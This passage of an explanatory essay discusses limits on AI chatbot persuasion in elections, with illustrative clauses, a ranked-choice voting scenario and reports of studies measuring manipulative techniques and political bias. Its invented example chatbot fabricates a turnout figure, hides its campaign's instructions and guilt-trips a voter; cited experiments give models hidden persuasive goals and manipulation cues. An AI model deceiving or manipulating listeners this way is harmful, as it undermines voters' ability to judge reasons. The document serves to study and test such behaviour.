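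A drafter also has to decide who, if anyone, can switch a limit off. In OpenAI's scheme, some instructions are fixed, users can explicitly override others, and context alone can override guidelines. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows how an earlier version used these levels. Developers and users could not override a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views", but users could change the default of taking an objective point of view. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having models follow a chain of command, even when some people would dislike the result, rather than choose which instructions to obey.

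Campaigns are usually in the middle of that chain, as the businesses that Anthropic calls operators. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises. For instance, an airline can forbid Claude to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. By this test, a campaign could restrict its chatbot to the supporters' case. The campaign would also have an obvious business reason to hide the chatbot's aim, since stating the aim and instructions roughly halved the persuasive effect in the British experiment.

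A better test is whose claim the limit protects. Disclosure and honest evidence protect the voter, so the campaign can't waive them for the voter, just as a car dealer can't waive the buyer's right to an accurate mileage. The voter can waive some protections, for example by asking for a one-sided speech. Anthropic's approach partly reflects this, because users keep some entitlements that operators cannot override, including one against manipulation that works against their interests. But a campaign might reply that its measure is in the voter's interests, so a drafter who wants to protect listener autonomy should prohibit manipulation whether or not it works against the listener's interests.

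### Six clauses and one voter

The clauses below are an illustration and come from no company's policy.

1. The system does not invent evidence, or state as fact anything it would doubt if someone asked about it in neutral terms.
2. If anyone has instructed the system to win people over, it tells the listener so, and names whoever is behind the instruction, before it starts to argue.
3. The system does not use fear, shame, guilt, urgency or affection to move a listener further than the facts justify.
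4. The system uses what it knows about a listener to find relevant reasons, never to find a weakness, and explains its choice if asked.
5. When a listener asks a factual question, or asks how good an argument is, the answer does not depend on what the listener or the operator would like it to be.
6. By default, the system gives the main arguments on each side at a length the listener can follow, and recommends a vote only on request.

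An operator can change only the default on balance and recommendations, and has to tell listeners if it does. Listeners can change that default too, and can ask for fiction, debating practice or plain encouragement, as long as they know that is what they are getting.

Suppose the campaign for ranked-choice voting puts a chatbot on its website. The campaign tells the chatbot to win votes, to make only the supporters' case, and to mention neither instruction. A voter writes that her father is 81 and has shaky hands, and asks whether the city would be more likely to reject his ballot under the new system. In this invented case, the city now rejects one ballot in 500 for marking errors, and similar cities with ranked ballots reject one in 200.

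The chatbot replies that rejected ballots are practically unheard of and that turnout rose by a fifth wherever cities made the change. It adds that her father would hate to be the reason she voted against fairness. The chatbot invented the turnout figure, and it answered a factual question about rejected ballots the way the campaign would like. It used her expressed concern for her father to make her feel guilty, and it has said nothing about its instructions.

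Under the clauses, the chatbot would begin by saying that the campaign runs it and wants her to vote yes, and that it will argue only that side. It would tell her that the risk does seem higher, at about five ballots in 1,000 compared with two, and explain how her father could get help or replace a spoiled ballot. It could then argue as forcefully as possible that the new system stops an unpopular candidate from winning on a split vote. It could leave out the opponents' complaint that the count is harder to follow, because she didn't ask about it and knows she is hearing one side.

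The clauses are less clear about what the chatbot should do if she mentions her father's hands but asks only why she should vote yes. The campaign has announced that its case is one-sided, so the chatbot would normally be allowed to omit the rejection rate. But her remark indicates which fact probably matters most to her. The clause on personal details forbids looking for weaknesses but doesn't require the chatbot to volunteer bad news. If a drafter thinks it should, adding this exchange as a worked example would help, because a model trained on the wording alone could learn either behavior.

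The opponents' chatbot would face the same limits. It could lead with the higher rejection rate and tell her that this rate bears directly on her father, but it couldn't tell her that the city will throw his vote away, because 995 ballots in 1,000 would count.

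## Testing whether a system keeps to the limits

The six clauses restrict how a chatbot persuades, so a test has to examine its methods. Counting how many voters changed their minds would be misleading. A chatbot might win over half its listeners by explaining vote-splitting clearly, without breaking any clause. One that shames voters breaks the clause on emotional pressure every time, even if they all ignore it.

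Researchers distinguish how often a system uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) from how much it changes beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). Means-based limits concern propensity. To measure it, testers have to use tasks that could elicit manipulation, since almost any chatbot can explain how officials count ballots without manipulating anyone. They also have to check that the system isn't keeping to the limits by refusing to answer or arguing weakly, which would deprive people of reasons they asked for.

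### Counting techniques and measuring effects

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both propensity and efficacy for Gemini 3 Pro in a study published in March 2026. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. They then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model or turned over six cards with written arguments. The model and the cards both argued for one side. Participants then rated their support again, and the researchers asked whether they would sign a petition and give part of their payment to a fictitious campaign group.

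Some participants talked to a model with manipulation instructions, which gave it a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. Others talked to a model with goal-only instructions, which gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make up misinformation. A language model then checked the replies from the policy experiments for eight cues taken from El-Sayed and colleagues' work: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, pressure to conform, false urgency, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt either the sources around them or their own perception.

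At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under the manipulation instructions and 8.8% under the goal-only instructions. The 8.8% figure should worry developers more, because an ordinary campaign is more likely to tell a chatbot to win votes than to tell it to frighten people. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a voter who received five replies would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer voters would see one, but some of those who did would see several.

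One of the study's measures of efficacy is how many participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards crossed the midpoint of the scale. After reading the cards, 174 crossed and 379 didn't, so the odds of crossing were 174 ÷ 379, or 0.46. With the goal-only model, 232 crossed and 276 didn't, so the odds were 0.84. The odds ratio is therefore 0.84 ÷ 0.46, or 1.83. For the model with manipulation instructions, it was 2.10.

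About 31% of these participants switched sides after the cards, 46% after talking to the goal-only model, and 49% after talking to the model with manipulation instructions. The model with manipulation instructions used cues in more than three times as many replies as the goal-only model, but its lead of about 3 percentage points was not statistically significant. The margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, so the instructions might have had a real advantage of several points. The two models also had similar effects on signing petitions and giving money.

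The results differed in other subjects. In the finance experiments, the manipulation instructions strengthened people's existing preferences more than the goal-only instructions did, and in the health experiments they led more people to switch. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the model that marked them, so one can't tell whether the cues explain those differences.

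Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't show that appeals to guilt make a model less persuasive, because the model may have used them mainly when someone was already resisting.

These findings mostly help the case for limits defined by technique. The case for banning guilt-tripping of voters does not depend on whether guilt trips work, and campaigns have less reason to object to a ban if their chatbots would persuade nearly as well without the cues. But measuring changes in opinion is a poor way to detect violations. In the policy experiments, a developer that measured only those changes would have found the two chatbots very similar, even though one used the cues far more often.

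The cue count also leaves out concealed aims, although both models had a hidden goal and so broke that limit in every conversation. It leaves out flattery, one-sided selection of evidence, invented statistics and an overwhelming number of claims too, so a system could score zero and still break most of the six clauses.

The count also depends on the accuracy of the judge, the model that does the counting. The judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, they agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and with ordinary raters no more often than chance. People evidently disagree about what counts as a guilt trip, so small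 differences in cue rates don't mean much.

Asking listeners is not a reliable test of whether a system keeps to the limits. Participants in the policy experiments rated whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective" on a scale from 1 to 5. The goal-only model averaged 3.7 and the model with manipulation instructions averaged 3.5, although both had secretly argued for one side.

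### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

DeliberationBench compares a chatbot's influence with that of deliberative polls, which many people consider fair. The polls' organisers pick participants at random and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion during the poll with the average change among people who discussed it with a chatbot.

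Participants were told to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and none of the six models was instructed to persuade. People who had talked to a chatbot about travel didn't show the resemblance to the polls, so chatbot use alone doesn't explain it. The six models influenced people in much the same way, even though participants rated some as considerably more accurate and enjoyable than others.

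On the political questions, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the spread (standard deviation) of people's answers fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change significantly after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. The increase in spread also wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group, so the discussions may not have caused it.

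A benchmark based on averages can miss this kind of difference. Suppose two voters rate ranked-choice voting at 4 and 6. After a deliberative poll, they rate it at 5.5 and 6.5, so the average rises by one point and the gap between them halves. If they instead talk to a flattering chatbot and then rate it at 4 and 8, the average rises by the same amount, but the gap doubles.

In an article for the Cosmos Institute, DeliberationBench's creators reject the idea of training a model on it, even if the training also rewards a narrower spread. They point out that a chatbot could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. A different random sample of citizens might also have changed their minds differently. And a chatbot could have better information than the poll's participants did, so it would be a mistake to penalise it for leading people elsewhere.

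Listener autonomy is another reason not to train a model to match the results of a deliberative poll. If a poll raised support for ranked-choice voting by one point, the model would be rewarded for raising voters' support by one point, whether it used evidence or shame. The developer would have made the result of one group's deliberation the target for everyone else. A deliberative poll deserves respect because its participants heard each other's reasons and could reject them, and a model can match the result without giving voters that opportunity.

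Hewitt and colleagues recommend using the benchmark as a warning sign instead. If a model's influence had no relation to the polls, or ran in the opposite direction, someone should find out why. Even this use needs fresh polls because the facts change, which is why they left out immigration. Of the 65 proposals they kept, 34 concern how chatbots should behave and only three concern ranked-choice voting.

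### Developers' tests of political bias

Most of the political tests that developers run measure fairness between sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts, in which testers make the same request from two opposing political positions. In the ballot-measure case, they might ask for one persuasive essay in favour and one against. A model then grades each pair. The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A pair with three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Two other scores measure how often the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

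Anthropic tested models for even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison wasn't perfectly equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic has found that such instructions can noticeably affect the result.

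OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without a good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. All the models showed more bias on charged questions, especially strongly worded liberal ones.

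This design is useful for detecting flattery, because a chatbot's account of the facts shouldn't change with the politics of the person asking. But some of its other criteria assume a particular policy. For example, a chatbot might lose marks for giving its own reasoned political opinion, even if a voter asked for it and would have no complaint.

OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of political bias. But most replies in the sample had nothing to do with politics. If one in twenty were political, one biased reply in 10,000 would mean that one in 500 political replies was biased, which is still low but twenty times the overall rate.

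Both tests check whether a developer's rules restrict one side's ideas more than the other's, which was the main worry about letting companies limit their own systems. But a chatbot that shamed supporters and opponents of the measure equally could still pass both tests. Treating the two sides equally can also be a mistake on a plain question of fact, such as whether the city's machines can count ranked ballots.

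Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". This is a reason to test viewpoint and method separately, because a company under pressure to look neutral could improve its score by making its chatbot vaguer. That would not help a voter who wants to hear the arguments.

Developers have continued this testing with newer models. The 2026 report that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5 includes sections on political even-handedness and election integrity. In an April 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic described a test of 600 requests. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The test checks whether Claude will help someone else mislead voters,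 so it doesn't show how Claude treats a voter who asks it about a ballot measure.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. If a model handles 300 harmful requests without a mistake, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate assumes the test requests resemble the ones people make.

### Simulated users and model judges

A developer can't recruit 10,000 people every time it releases a model, so testers often have another language model play the listener. DeliberationBench proposes testing each new model this way and running a human study only when the simulation gives abnormal results. This works only if simulated people respond to persuasion roughly as real people do.

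So far, AI systems often don't keep to the limits. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, had ten models try to change the opinion of a simulated voter. The persuaders moved it in the intended direction in 82% to 99% of attempts. In a separate test, they tried to influence how models voted and succeeded in 65% to 94% of attempts. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at changing opinions and the highest at changing votes, so the ranking of persuaders depended on the task.

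These success rates may depend more on the listeners than on the persuaders. Liu and colleagues attribute them to training that teaches models to please people. When they trained two small models to resist persuasion, the average change in opinion fell by 62% for one and 49% for the other, although the persuaders were the same.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with real ones more directly. People talked with GPT-5 and reported their belief after each of its messages, so the researchers could see when their beliefs changed. About half of the people barely changed their belief. The rest tended to change theirs a lot early on and then return partway to their original position, which a survey taken only before and after the conversation would have missed.

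The researchers then replaced GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated, on every turn, that the proposition was true or that it was false. An ordinary language model playing the listener changed its view more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. On internet censorship, one simulated listener hardly responded to GPT-5 but moved by 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the persuader repeated itself. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked second with ordinary simulated listeners, and first when the researchers also told the listeners how their beliefs were connected.

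Moore and colleagues built a better simulated listener by keeping track of its beliefs outside the language model. Their program stores a set of related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans and whether social media makes people stupid, and records how each affects the others. It splits each message into claims, updates the beliefs they affect, and then has a language model write a reply. The repetitive persuader ranked last with this listener.

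The improvement is still tentative. A model rated how humanlike each listener was, giving the new simulated listener 81 out of 100, real participants 80, and the ordinary simulated listener 65. But the new listener was barely more accurate than the others at predicting how particular people's beliefs about a single proposition would change.

Simulated users are more useful for measuring propensity, because a tester can observe what the chatbot says whether or not the listener reacts realistically. Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated policy conversations alongside their human experiments. Cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under manipulation instructions, 22.3% under goal-only instructions, and 1.9% under instructions to help the listener reach a decision. The order was the same as in conversations with people, so simulations can help a developer compare two versions of a chatbot or find techniques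 it will use. But the first two figures are more than double those from the human conversations, so simulations are a poor guide to how many voters will encounter those techniques.

Model judges have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's even-handedness test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Despite this agreement, the models could be making the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Missing this is a serious error in a test of listener autonomy, because a voter who gets such an answer doesn't get the argument they asked for.

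*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives a broader reason not to judge reasoning by how polite it sounds. In 1,980 simulated debates on topics from real citizens' assemblies, groups of five AI agents matched human groups for respectful, well-justified discussion, but the debates made the agents' reasoning only slightly more consistent. A judge that rewarded courtesy and the appearance of balance would have scored the agents highly.

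### A test for each limit

No single test covers all six clauses, but a developer could combine several. The developer would change one thing at a time, such as the campaign's instructions or what the voter has revealed, and check whether the chatbot's persuasion methods change when they shouldn't.

| Limit | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Tells the system to win votes, checks its claims against sources, then asks it about the same claims in neutral terms | A source doesn't support the claim, or the system doubts a claim it gave the voter as fact |
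| Hidden aims | Tells the system to persuade and to conceal this | It argues before stating its aim and sponsor, or denies them when asked |
| Emotional pressure | Compares its replies when told to inform and when told to persuade | It stirs up more fear, guilt, shame, urgency or affection than the facts justify |
| Exploiting weaknesses | Asks the same question with and without a personal detail, such as a recent bereavement | The detail changes the pressure it applies instead of the information it offers |
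| Answers that please | Asks a factual question as a supporter, an opponent and an undecided voter, over several turns | The facts or its stated confidence change with the person asking |
| Balance by default | Asks an open question about the measure, then asks for each side's best case | It leaves out a main argument, buries the voter in claims, recommends a vote unasked, or argues one side feebly on request |

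Simulated users could generate thousands of these conversations, and a model could flag the suspicious ones. People with different politics should then review the flagged conversations, along with a random sample of the rest to check for any the model missed. Supporters of each side should also read the chatbot's case for their view. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side in terms that side would recognise, and its supporters can best judge whether Claude does.

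Experiments with real people, like the disclosure experiments, would still be useful for checking whether listeners understood a notice of the chatbot's aim. An unusual change in opinion would also be a reason to read the conversations closely, but a large change shouldn't count as a failure if reviewers find only good arguments there.

Some of the test prompts should stay secret. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which lets outsiders check its results but also lets any developer train a model to do well on them. An independent auditor could keep a separate set and replace it before each election.

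### Whether the listener can still assess the reasons

None of these tests measures whether people can still weigh the reasons after talking with the chatbot, which is the main concern of listener autonomy. The experiment with emotionally worded fallacies came closest, because it tested whether readers could spot a bad argument. But readers judged short written passages immediately, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a long conversation.

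One way to test a system would be to correct a false claim it made and measure whether the claim still affects listeners. Suppose one group of voters hears a chatbot's case for ranked-choice voting, including a false claim about turnout, and a similar group hears the same case without that claim. Researchers then tell the first group that the claim was false. If the first group's average support falls from 62 out of 100 to about 55, the same as the second group's, people have dropped the support that rested on the claim. If it falls only to 61, the claim is still affecting them after they have learned that it is false.

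Researchers could also ask participants for the strongest objection to their new opinion, then show some of them a good objection and others a poor one. People who are still weighing reasons should respond more to the good one. If both groups are equally dismissive, the conversation with the AI may have left them unable to examine their new opinion. A comparison group that read a balanced leaflet instead would show how much of the dismissal is ordinary stubbornness.

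The Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner uses, could help with part of the problem. Political scientists developed it for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate statements about an issue, such as "a winner should need majority support", and rank the possible policies. For each pair of participants, researchers measure how closely their ratings agree and how closely their rankings agree, then take the difference. If two participants' ratings have a correlation of 0.7 but their rankings have a correlation of only 0.2, the difference is 0.5. A group scores higher when the average difference across all pairs is smaller.

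If a chatbot shamed some voters into supporting the measure without changing what they thought about majorities or simple ballots, the mismatch would probably grow. The index might not detect an invented turnout figure, because voters who believed it might change their ratings and rankings together. The index would therefore work best alongside the test in which researchers withdraw a false claim.

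Long-term effects are the hardest to test. Shiffrin is concerned with influences on a person's thinking over the long term, while most of these experiments lasted a few minutes. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they didn't study companionship or effects on whole groups. To learn whether people who have confided in the same chatbot for two years can still argue with it, researchers would have to follow them for about that long, and the company that runs the chatbot would have to allow the study.
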